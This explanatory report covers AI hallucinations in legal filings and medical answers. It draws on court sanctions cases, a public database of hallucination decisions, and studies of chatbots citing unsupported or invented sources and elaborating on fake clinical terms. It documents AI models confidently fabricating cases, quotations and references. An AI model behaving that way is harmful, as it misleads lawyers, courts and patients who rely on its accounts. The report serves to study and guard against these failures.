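Anyone who looks up an invented case finds either nothing or a different case. Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free database CourtListener, offers a lookup tool. Writing for the organization in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) explains that the tool shows whether a case exists but not whether it supports the point it is cited for. A lookup of *Washington* and *Anthony* would have found both cases and shown no problem.

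False quotations also tend to be attributed to cases that lawyers know. In early 2026, two federal appeals courts sanctioned lawyers for briefs that misquoted *Fox v. Vice*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision on legal fees. One brief attributed four false quotations to the case, and the other attributed three. A judge who half remembered the case would have recognized its name and subject.

Some citations are partly real. In one of those two appeals, *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the lawyers cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* as a published Sixth Circuit decision. Bush (2026), writing for the court, explains that the volume and page number lead to unrelated decisions from a different circuit. But the Sixth Circuit did issue an unpublished decision with that name in 2023. The lawyers claimed that *Jones* exempted people who represent themselves from a certain kind of sanction, but the court in the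 real case had upheld that kind of sanction. A hurried reader who searched only for the name would have concluded that the citation was correct except for its number.

Howe could probably have checked the three passages in an hour, though the brief's other citations needed checking too. A keyword search of each source would have shown within minutes that the quotations were missing. To check the description of *Washington*, he would have had to read pages 983 and 984, where the court upheld the increase, just before the page the brief cited. *Anthony* would have taken more reading, because the defendant's concession is on page 698 and the reason for the ruling is on pages 700 and 701. Howe evidently spent his six hours on the draft without opening these sources, even though his office had Westlaw, which contains both opinions.

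The keyword search works only because CoCounsel put the false wording in quotation marks. If it had misparaphrased *Washington* instead, the brief would have been just as wrong, but there would have been no quotation to search for. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer in another case who created this problem while trying to fix his errors. After a finding that his quotations didn't exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

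### From *Mata v. Avianca* to more than 2,000 decisions

The best-known case of this kind is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided on 22 June 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT to research their opposition to an airline's motion to dismiss a passenger's injury claim, and they cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. The lawyers stood by the citations when the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned them, and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

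These details of the case come from Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions from around the world. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side isn't enough. He also includes some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He doesn't try to track all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

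The count stood at 2,184 on 10 October 2026. It had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, a profile of Charlotin in the American Bar Association's magazine. More than two thirds of the decisions are American, and the table shows how the American entries grew. The first column of figures comes from Langham (2026), *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*. The second comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, which counted the entries in the database's downloadable file.

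| Year of decision | All US entries (as of 27 July 2026) | US entries involving a lawyer (as of 10 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

The jump in 2025 probably overstates the growth. Charlotin started the database in April 2025, so he had to search for earlier decisions, while readers have since sent him new ones as they appear.

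The growth may now have stopped. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. But the latest figures are likely to rise, because some decisions reach the database late. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but at the end of that period it had only 117 for the fourth quarter, so some of the new entries must have been older decisions. Cases probably fell from the first quarter to the third, but the apparent drop in the fourth may be mostly due to late entries.

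Vaquill counted 885 American entries (59%) that involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) that involved a lawyer. The rest involved judges, expert witnesses and others. The lawyers' share has hardly changed since 2025. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI, so this split doesn't show which group is more careless.

Vaquill also looked at which tools the lawyers had used, but only 117 of the 587 database entries include that information. About 57 of these list ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 list products sold specifically to lawyers. Howe's use of CoCounsel was therefore not a rare exception, although the sample is small and courts are more likely to learn which tool a lawyer used if the lawyer volunteers it.

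### Mostly the errors that are easiest to find

Charlotin sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated law. The 50 entries that Charlotin listed for decisions from 13 to 26 January 2026 give an idea of the mix:

| Kind of error | Entries with at least one |
|---|---|
| Fabricated case, statute or other material | 47 |
| Misrepresented source | 16 |
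| False quotation | 11 |
| Overturned case presented as current | 2 |

An entry can have several kinds of error, so the figures add up to more than 50. Only three entries had no fabricated material, as in *Farris*.

The Stanford test of legal research tools had nearly the opposite result, with most errors coming from real documents that the tools had misread or that didn't apply. Part of the difference is that many people in the database probably used general chatbots without access to a legal database. But the difference would also arise if courts easily found fabricated cases and missed many of the other errors. A fabricated case is obvious once a judge can't find it, but a judge who finds a real case on the right subject may see no reason to read further. The database is therefore poor evidence that people rarely misstate real cases, though it is good evidence that they file invented ones.

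In the University of North Carolina Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian similarly writes that the known cases are only those in which someone got caught and a court reported it. His figures show that even the known cases are hard to count. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put a warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

The count also can't give an error rate, because nobody collects the number of filings that were checked thoroughly and found to be clean. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) notes that the total, then 719, was tiny compared with the number of lawsuits in the United States each year. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Invented cases may well appear in only a small share of filings, but comparing the count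 with all lawsuits makes the tools look safer than they are, because most lawsuits don't involve any legal research by AI.

Better data would require checking a random sample of filings for errors. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) includes a more modest proposal from Oliver Roberts, who would require courts to report AI-related sanctions to the office that administers the federal courts. This would replace a volunteer's count with an official one, but it would still miss every error that the courts had missed.

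Some entries in such lists may not involve AI. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked them properly but denied using generative AI for that part of the brief, and the court didn't determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that a commercial tracker of AI failures, separate from Charlotin's, listed the case anyway. Courts can also be imprecise about whether AI was used. The judges in *Farris* cited *Whiting* as an earlier "artificial-intelligence misstep", but according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers* (2026), the *Whiting* court never expressly found that the lawyers had used AI.

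### How courts respond

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and two other states, sanctioned the lawyer Heather Hersh in February 2026. Her errors resembled those in *Farris*, but she responded differently. The judges found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in a reply brief she had filed in an appeal about legal fees. For example, the brief claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a sanction, when the decision had affirmed the sanction.

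Hersh first replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and didn't mention AI. When the judges asked which versions, she named several free databases. The judges read those databases' summaries of the cases she had cited and didn't find the false quotations. She eventually admitted to using AI, but the judges didn't believe her claim that she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. Elrod (2026) ordered her to pay $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* and wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

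The two lawyers in *Whiting*, Van Irion and Russ Egli, responded even worse. They had filed briefs in three related appeals over an incident at a city fireworks show in Tennessee. A footnote in the city's brief suggested that some of their citations were not genuine. The judges then found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations, not counting possible typing errors. When they ordered the lawyers to explain, Irion and Egli replied that the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it instead of a judge, and they accused the court of harassment.

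The Sixth Circuit ordered the lawyers to pay the other side's legal fees for all three appeals and double its costs, and fined each of them $15,000. A federal rule allows an appeals court to award fees and double costs if an appeal is frivolous. The judges held that an appeal can be frivolous because of how a lawyer argues it, even if a better argument was available. A court can therefore punish false citations without deciding whether the appeal might have succeeded with honest ones. The rule doesn't allow fines, so the judges imposed those under their inherent power to punish abuse of the courts, which requires bad faith.

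| Case | Errors | The lawyers' response | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | At least six invented decisions | Stood by them and submitted fake copies | $5,000 in total |
| *Fletcher* (2026) | 16 false quotations, five misstatements | Evasive, late and partial admission | $2,500 |
| *Whiting* (2026) | More than two dozen fake citations and misstatements | Refused to answer | $15,000 each, legal fees, double costs |
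| *Farris* (2026) | Three false quotations, two misdescribed precedents | Full admission | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case |

Candor seems to have made a large difference, but the table alone can't prove it. Among the three cases from 2026, the most candid lawyer, in *Farris*, also had the fewest errors, and the most defiant lawyers, in *Whiting*, had the most. Irion and Egli had also faced discipline for dishonesty before. Judges' written reasons are better evidence. Besides Elrod's remark, Vaquill quotes a June 2026 decision, *Lnu v. Blanche*, in which the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they corrected their filing.

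A correction can also be inadequate if it removes only the fake citations. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The federal court in Oregon called this a coverup. The resulting penalties and fees totaled $110,204, the largest amount involving an American lawyer in Vaquill's count.

Most lawyers pay much less or nothing. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 list a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000, and 116 list a professional sanction. Judges on the same court can also disagree about sanctions. In a bankruptcy appeal described in UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, the majority of a Seventh Circuit panel only reminded a lawyer to be careful, while Judge Hamilton, in dissent, counted "an astonishing number" of wrong or hallucinated citations and wanted sanctions.

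Langham writes that judges have run out of patience, but her figures so far show no sign that the typical response has become harsher. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 American entries from 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 from the first seven months of 2026 (9%). Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a decision on sanctions, so the final shares will be higher.

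It is also unclear how much sanctions deter. The *Whiting* judges wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate", since new cases kept coming. Elrod wrote in the same quarter that the problem was getting worse. That quarter remains the peak, and larger fines may have contributed to the decline since, but the figures are also consistent with Charlotin's explanation that the tools have improved. If he is right, the decline is little evidence that lawyers have begun to check. Errors of the kind in *Farris* could even be going unnoticed, since a tool that invents fewer cases can still misstate real ones.

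### Errors by arbitrators and judges

When a lawyer files a false citation, the other side and the judge both have a chance to catch it. There are fewer safeguards when the person deciding the case makes the mistake. In 2025 Michel Jeanniot, an arbitrator in Montréal, decided a dispute between an association of residential care providers and a public health authority. He upheld the contract's short time limit for claims and ruled for the health authority.

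Judge Martin Sheehan of the Québec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026. Sookman (2026) published long translated extracts from the judgment. Jeanniot had supported his reasoning with four decisions and an article that nobody could find. The reference numbers of three of the decisions led to cases on unrelated subjects, and Québec's legal information service confirmed that the fourth didn't exist. A similar reference number led to a real decision about a 30-day limit, but a statute had set that limit, so the decision wouldn't have supported his point about contracts.

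The health authority objected that the court couldn't conclude without expert evidence that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only that something is more likely than not. The five references were the only legal authorities behind the arbitrator's own reasoning, and all five were false. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision, so the award could not stand.

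The references are strong evidence that Jeanniot didn't read his sources, but weaker evidence that a machine made the decision, because he could have reached his own view first and then asked a chatbot for support. Sheehan didn't need to settle that question to find the defect serious, since a party could reasonably believe that properly reviewing the case law would have changed the arbitrator's mind. He limited the ruling by allowing that an award might survive if the use of AI had been minimal or had concerned a less important issue.

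Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the ruling the first publicly reported annulment of an arbitral award because of AI-generated reasoning. The parties had to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, more than eight months after the original award.

Charlotin's database also has a few entries for judges. Langham counts four in the United States in 2025 and another four by late July 2026. An entry from January 2026 attributes four fabricated cases to a judge in a matter before the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India. These numbers are very small, but they may be especially incomplete. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations, whereas a judge's mistake may go unnoticed unless someone appeals.

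A false citation in a judgment can also spread through the databases that lawyers and AI tools search. This happened by accident in *Mata* after Judge Castel attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his decision as an example, with a watermark that warned against citing it. The UNC librarian found that Westlaw and Lexis had both at first imported the opinion's full text and added links to the fake citations in it. Within days the publishers replaced the text with an image. Both now put warnings on decisions that discuss suspect citations, but they can do this only when they know a citation is suspect.

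### Rules that require checking

Some judges have responded by requiring everyone to disclose the use of AI. On 28 May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court instead amended its rules to make everyone who signs a court filing vouch that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited" (*In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, 2026). The rule applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves, whether or not they use AI. Sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The court also barred Florida's lower courts from setting their own AI disclosure and certification requirements, which had begun to differ from place to place.

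It makes sense for the rule to cover all citations, because a judge then doesn't have to establish where a false one came from. That was difficult in *Fletcher* and impossible in the Nebraska case. Disclosure of AI use is also a poor guide to accuracy, because a lawyer can use AI and check every citation, or avoid AI and copy a wrong one from an old brief.

The Florida rule covers the first two of the four checks on a citation, that the source exists and that it contains the quoted words. It covers the other two less clearly. "Accurately cited" presumably excludes a case that held the opposite, but the court didn't define the phrase. A correct citation to an overruled case could arguably meet that requirement, although signers must also have "good grounds" for what they file.

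The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered its own rule, which would have required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Many of the 13 public comments called this unnecessary because lawyers already have to submit accurate information. The court agreed and only posted a reminder. *Farris* and *Fletcher* support the view that existing rules are enough to punish a lawyer afterward. But a certification may not prevent errors. Howe already had a duty to verify, and someone who signs a brief without opening the sources may sign a certification just as easily. A clear rule is probably more useful to people without a lawyer, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

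Requiring proof that someone has opened the source may work better than a signature. In January 2026 a federal court in Montana ordered a man representing himself to file a paper copy of every authority he cited. A more general proposal by Shay Elbaum, which Lawyer Ex Machina also describes, would require everyone to attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. This would expose most invented ones with little extra work for honest lawyers, who should have the text anyway. The rule wouldn't have helped in *Farris*, because *Washington* and *Anthony* are both published, and even if Howe had attached them, someone would still have had to read them.

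## Medical answers whose sources do not support them

In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an automated pipeline called SourceCheckup to check whether the web pages that models cite for medical claims contain those claims. Even the best system in the preprint, GPT-4 with web search, gave sources that fully supported only 54% of its answers. *Nature Communications* published a later version of the study in 2025.

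### How SourceCheckup judges an answer

The researchers downloaded 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and r/AskDocs (a Reddit forum for medical questions). GPT-4 wrote one question from each page. New questions were less likely than existing exam questions to be in the models' training data.

Five systems then answered each question briefly and listed sources. GPT-4 split every answer into statements that someone could check separately. For example, one answer said that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain genetic variant have documented disease from iron overload. GPT-4 split this into two statements, since a source might support one figure and not the other.

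Next, software downloaded the cited pages. GPT-4 compared one statement with the text of one page at a time and judged whether the page supported the statement. It checked every pair, so an answer with three statements and two sources needed six verdicts. A statement passed if at least one source supported it.

This rule is lenient, because a sentence with the wrong footnote still passed if another source in the list supported it. The verdicts also cover only whether the sources support a statement, so a statement that failed may well have been true.

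Since GPT-4 did most of the work, the researchers had doctors check each step. One doctor found that all 100 questions in a sample made sense and fitted their source pages. The splitting step missed six statements in 72 answers, but all 330 it produced came from the answers. For the judging step, three doctors independently assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4's judgments matched the majority's on 88% of the pairs.

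The doctors agreed with each other only about 85% of the time, and GPT-4's average agreement with each doctor separately was also about 85%. Its 88% agreement with their majority verdict makes it look slightly better by comparison, because taking a majority reduces the effect of individual doctors' mistakes. GPT-4 agreed with doctors equally well on answers from Claude 2.1, so it doesn't seem to have favored its own answers.

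### With and without web search

| System (January 2024) | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

The four systems without search had to generate web addresses from their training, and many of the addresses didn't work. Most of the missing pages had probably never existed, since the Internet Archive had copies of at most 6.5% of any model's dead links. Of the working links from GPT-4 without search, 44% led to a page that didn't support anything in the answer, as did about two thirds of those from the other three models.

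Search nearly eliminated both problems. Only 4% of the working links from GPT-4 with search supported nothing in the answer. The pages were relevant, but the model added statements that they didn't contain, and at least one statement contradicted the page it cited. Doctors reviewed 110 of the statements in these answers that the automatic judge had marked as unsupported, and confirmed 105. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the low score, though the doctors didn't look for unsupported statements that the judge had missed.

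Another explanation for the score is that GPT-4 with search gave no sources in more than a fifth of its answers, although the prompt asked for them. Those answers apparently count as unsupported. If they were of average length, the sources in the remaining answers supported about 87% of the statements (0.694/0.8) and fully supported about 68% of the answers (0.543/0.8). So roughly a third of the answers with sources contained at least one statement that the sources didn't support.

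### How small error rates add up

A long answer has more chances to go wrong. If a share $q$ of statements lack support and each statement fails independently of the others, the probability that an answer with $n$ statements contains at least one unsupported statement is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

GPT-4 with search averaged about six statements per answer. The hand-checked research answers in *HalluHard* had about twelve claims each.

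| Statements without support | Answer of 6 statements | Answer of 12 | Answer of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 64% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 88% |

Even if a model's sources support 95% of its statements, most of its answers with 14 or more statements would contain an unsupported one.

These figures are somewhat too high for real answers, because unsupported statements tend to occur together. One poor source can leave several statements in one answer unsupported while other answers are fully supported. With 13% of statements unsupported, as in the estimate for GPT-4's sourced answers, the formula gives a 57% chance of at least one unsupported statement among six, but the actual share of answers with one was about 32%. For the same reason, if one statement in an answer turns out to be unsupported, the rest of that answer deserves more suspicion.

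### Newer models and tools for doctors

All five systems in SourceCheckup are now obsolete, and nobody appears to have repeated the full test on the leading models of late 2026. The closest comparison is *HalluHard*, in which 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims about medical guidelines failed even with web search, about the same as the 31% of statements from GPT-4 with search that were unsupported in 2024. The *HalluHard* questions were deliberately hard, whereas SourceCheckup's could often be answered from a single well-known page, so the similar rates don't show that models failed to improve in those two years.

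Smaller tests of newer models mostly checked whether references were real, and their results varied widely. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, and between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less helpful to someone who wants to read further but less misleading than inventing a paper.

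In *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, the researchers asked four chatbots for articles on the toxicity of aflatoxin, a poison that molds produce. Over three attempts they wanted 30 articles from each:

| Chatbot | Real articles | With every detail correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30 | 22 |
| ChatGPT | 27 | 21 |
| Perplexity | 9 | 4 |
| Meta AI | 0 | 0 |

Perplexity produced all nine of its articles in one attempt and none in the other two. A ranking of the chatbots means little because the test used only one query, but the test does show that results can vary widely between attempts. Someone who tried Perplexity once and got real articles would have had the wrong idea of what to expect the next time.

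Asking a chatbot for sources doesn't reliably produce better ones. *Trust, truth and transparency* compared nine chatbots' answers to common surgical questions with and without a request for citations. The request significantly increased the number of references from six chatbots, including ChatGPT-5, but significantly improved average reference quality for only one, Perplexity's research mode.

Some companies make search tools for doctors, such as OpenEvidence, which answers from the medical literature. Restricting a general tool's sources can also help. In one test on neurology questions, limiting Perplexity to authoritative neurology websites raised its share of correct answers by 8 to 18 percentage points and made its answers less variable. The restricted version did at least as well as OpenEvidence, so a general search assistant with a good list of sites can match a specialist product,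 at least in neurology. But the test didn't measure whether the citations supported the answers. Doctors who use these tools for their citations still lack a published figure comparable to SourceCheckup's.

### An audit of five chatbots

In April 2026, *BMJ Open* published an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek that attracted wide press coverage. Nicholas Tiller, a researcher at the Lundquist Institute in California, led the team, which asked each chatbot 50 questions in February 2025, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the versions as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from 2022, so it was already old when the team tested it.

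Some questions were closed, with a short answer on which scientists agree, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" Others were open and usually called for a list, such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?" According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, two experts on each subject rated the answers on accuracy, completeness and whether each answer gave unscientific claims the same standing as scientific ones. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the publisher's press release, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm.

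The experts rated 19.6% of the 250 answers as highly problematic and another 30% as somewhat problematic. Answers to open questions were rated much worse. The table uses the counts in Ticong (2026), *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, and its middle column is calculated on the assumption that half the questions were open.

| Kind of question | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
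|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 75 (60%) | 41 (33%) | 9 (7%) |
| Open | 51 (41%) | 34 (27%) | 40 (32%) |

Length may explain part of this difference, as it did in the legal test, because a list gives a chatbot more chances to include something bad. The chatbots answered best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. This may be because public health agencies have published a great deal about vaccines and cancer, while much of the writing about diets and supplements is advertising or personal opinion, but the audit didn't test this.

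The chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality, but Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected by chance. The press release gives Grok's number as 29 of 50, but this is probably the count of all its problematic answers. There were only 49 highly problematic answers in total, so if 29 had been Grok's, the other four chatbots would have averaged five each, and the difference in quality would have been obvious.

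The team asked the chatbots for ten scientific references with each answer to a closed question and scored how complete the references were. The median score was 40%, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list for any question. In this part of the audit, the team checked only whether references were real and complete, while SourceCheckup also involved reading the cited pages.

### Certain in tone, with a standard disclaimer

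The chatbots declined only two of the 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) reports that when the team asked for the best anabolic steroids for building muscle, Meta AI replied that it couldn't give information on the illegal use of drugs. When asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, it suggested seeing a medical professional. Tiller considered both replies responsible, and said it was "unbelievably infrequent" for a chatbot to admit that it didn't know something or to challenge the question.

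Meta AI declined both times because the subject was illegal or risky, not because it didn't know the answer. A model can refuse for those reasons without estimating whether its answer would be right. But for most of the closed questions, "I don't know" would have been a bad answer too. Scientists know whether 5G causes cancer, and a chatbot should give the answer.

Accounts of the audit seem to conflict on the chatbots' tone. BMJ Group writes that the chatbots answered with confidence and certainty and "few caveats or disclaimers". But Ticong's counts for each chatbot add up to 179 of 250 answers (72%) that contained a caveat or recommended seeing an expert. The counts range from 28 of 50 for ChatGPT to 44 of 50 for Gemini.

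Both descriptions can be right if most of the disclaimers were standard ones, such as advice to consult a doctor. That advice applies to the whole answer, whether the answer is correct or dangerous, so it doesn't tell the reader which of five recommended supplements has no evidence behind it. A useful caveat would have to be attached to the doubtful claim, and the audit's remarks about certainty suggest that such caveats were rare.

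Some answers also hedged on settled facts. Tiller said Grok's answer on Covid-19 vaccines had "elements of false balance" that made it seem as though scientists were still debating whether the vaccines protect against severe illness. Simply training chatbots to hedge more could therefore make some of these answers worse.

### What leading questions can show

Tiller's team wrote the audit's questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation or bad advice, in subjects where misinformation is common, so the results don't measure the error rate for ordinary health questions. The team acknowledges that this approach may have overstated the problem. For example, "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" assumes there are benefits, and a chatbot has to reject that premise to answer well.

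But people do ask such questions. Someone who has read that raw milk is healthy would naturally phrase a question that way, and a parent could easily ask "What are the risks of vaccinating my children?" The audit is reasonable evidence about how these chatbots answered people who already half believed something false. The team didn't ask neutral versions of the same questions, so the audit can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject.

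Draelos and colleagues, cited in the rosacea comparison, gave four chatbots questions from patients seeking advice and found that the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, four newer chatbots answered eleven questions each about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers (18.2%) contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity.

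The newer models' better result probably has at least as much to do with the subject as with the age of the models, since few people spread myths about wrist ligaments. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* examined 290 answers about vegetarian and vegan diets, a subject closer to the audit's worst one, and found potentially harmful content from all five chatbots it tested.

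Models can also struggle with ordinary questions that nobody designed to mislead them. In SourceCheckup, GPT-4 with search gave fully supported answers to nearly 80% of the questions based on Mayo Clinic pages but only about 30% of those based on Reddit posts. Wu and colleagues suggest that questions like the Reddit ones are open-ended, draw on many sources and sometimes contain mistaken premises. A test made up only of textbook questions would therefore have understated the problem for the public.

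### Patients and doctors

*When fluency outpaces provenance* considers whether a medical source exists and supports the claim, and also whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. Adequacy depends on the study's design, the people studied, the authority of the institution behind the source, and whether the source is up to date.

A patient who follows the usual advice to check an answer's source may find a page about the right disease on a familiar website and can easily assume that it supports the answer. Reading the page closely enough to tell takes time, and the paper notes that many users also lack the language skills, the knowledge of the field or access to the journals. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warns that false or misattributed references can create a false sense of legitimacy, including for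 patients who try to verify an answer.

For a patient, the hardest part of checking an answer is judging whether its source is adequate. Researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, for which some private clinics sell stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). A clinic's misleading page may still say what the chatbot attributes to it, in which case the citation would pass SourceCheckup's test. A patient also has little reason to doubt a page that looks like any other medical website.

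Doctors can also check an answer against what they already know. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors described doing this, as well as relying on gut feeling, rereading the output, and challenging the model with further questions. Such checks should catch an absurd dose but are less likely to catch an error that sounds right. They work worst on unfamiliar conditions, which doctors have the most reason to look up.

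Doctors in that study also checked which sources a tool had used and said this gave them a sense of security. Checking a source's publisher is a sensible way to spot marketing, but it does little to show whether the page supports the claim. The models in SourceCheckup mostly cited excellent websites. Gemini Pro cited the Mayo Clinic most often, in a quarter of its links, yet the sources it cited supported only 14% of its statements.

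Reading the sources takes time. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, experienced reviewers needed 10 to 60 minutes per evidence review to assess and fact-check a model's answers to background questions. Someone preparing a clinical guideline can spend that long, but a family doctor between appointments usually can't. The practical choice for that doctor is to check only the one or two statements that would change the treatment.

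Many patients never see a doctor who could check a chatbot's answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a West Health-Gallup Center survey of about 5,600 American adults, published in April 2026, which found that a quarter used chatbots for health information. From the survey responses, the center estimates that about 14 million people had skipped seeing a health professional because of an AI tool's answer.

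## False details in clinical cases and advice that could harm

A medical answer can also go wrong because of a false detail in the question. Patients misremember the names of tests, and clinical notes contain typing errors. Mahmud Omar and researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York tested how language models respond to such details in an experiment published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. Doctors wrote 300 short fictional patient cases, each containing one invented disease, sign or test.

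### One invented term per case

A model failed a case if it accepted the false detail and elaborated on it. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the six models failed 50% to 82.7% of cases. GPT-4o did best, failing 53% with its usual settings.

In a made-up example, a case describes a man with chest pain, a normal heart tracing and a high level of "serum mardolin", a test that doesn't exist. A good answer would address the chest pain and point out that the test is unknown. A model might instead answer that high mardolin suggests heart muscle damage and recommend repeating the test in a few hours. That would be reasonable advice about troponin, a real test for heart damage, so a model can produce it just by treating "mardolin" like a familiar word. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the same pattern in the real experiment, in which chatbots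 confidently explained conditions and treatments that don't exist.

A model can't be certain that a test is invented, because the test may be newer than the model's training data. But "I don't recognize this test" would be true whether or not the test exists, and it would prompt the doctor to check the name.

The group's next study used false advice instead of invented words. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the researchers added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes and gave the notes to nine models. In one note, they advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models treated this as ordinary guidance. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that the wording of a claim affects the models more than its correctness does, which fits the earlier experiments with false retrieved passages.

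### What a warning changes

Omar's team also ran the 300 cases with an extra line in the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate. The average failure rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%.

The researchers then changed the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Setting it to zero, so that the model always picked the most probable token, made no significant difference. Going along with the invented term was therefore usually the model's most probable response rather than a random slip.

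GPT-5, a newer model, did worse without the warning but much better with it. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that it adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs without a warning prompt and 7.67% with one. The warning contained no medical knowledge, so GPT-5 must already have been able to identify most of the terms as suspect, but it didn't flag them until the prompt raised the possibility. Similarly, changing the stated scoring rule was enough to change how often GPT-5-mini abstained on factual questions.

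Every medical chatbot should probably have such a warning built in, but the warning could also make a model treat rare but genuine findings as errors. An experiment in which every case contains an invented detail can't detect this.

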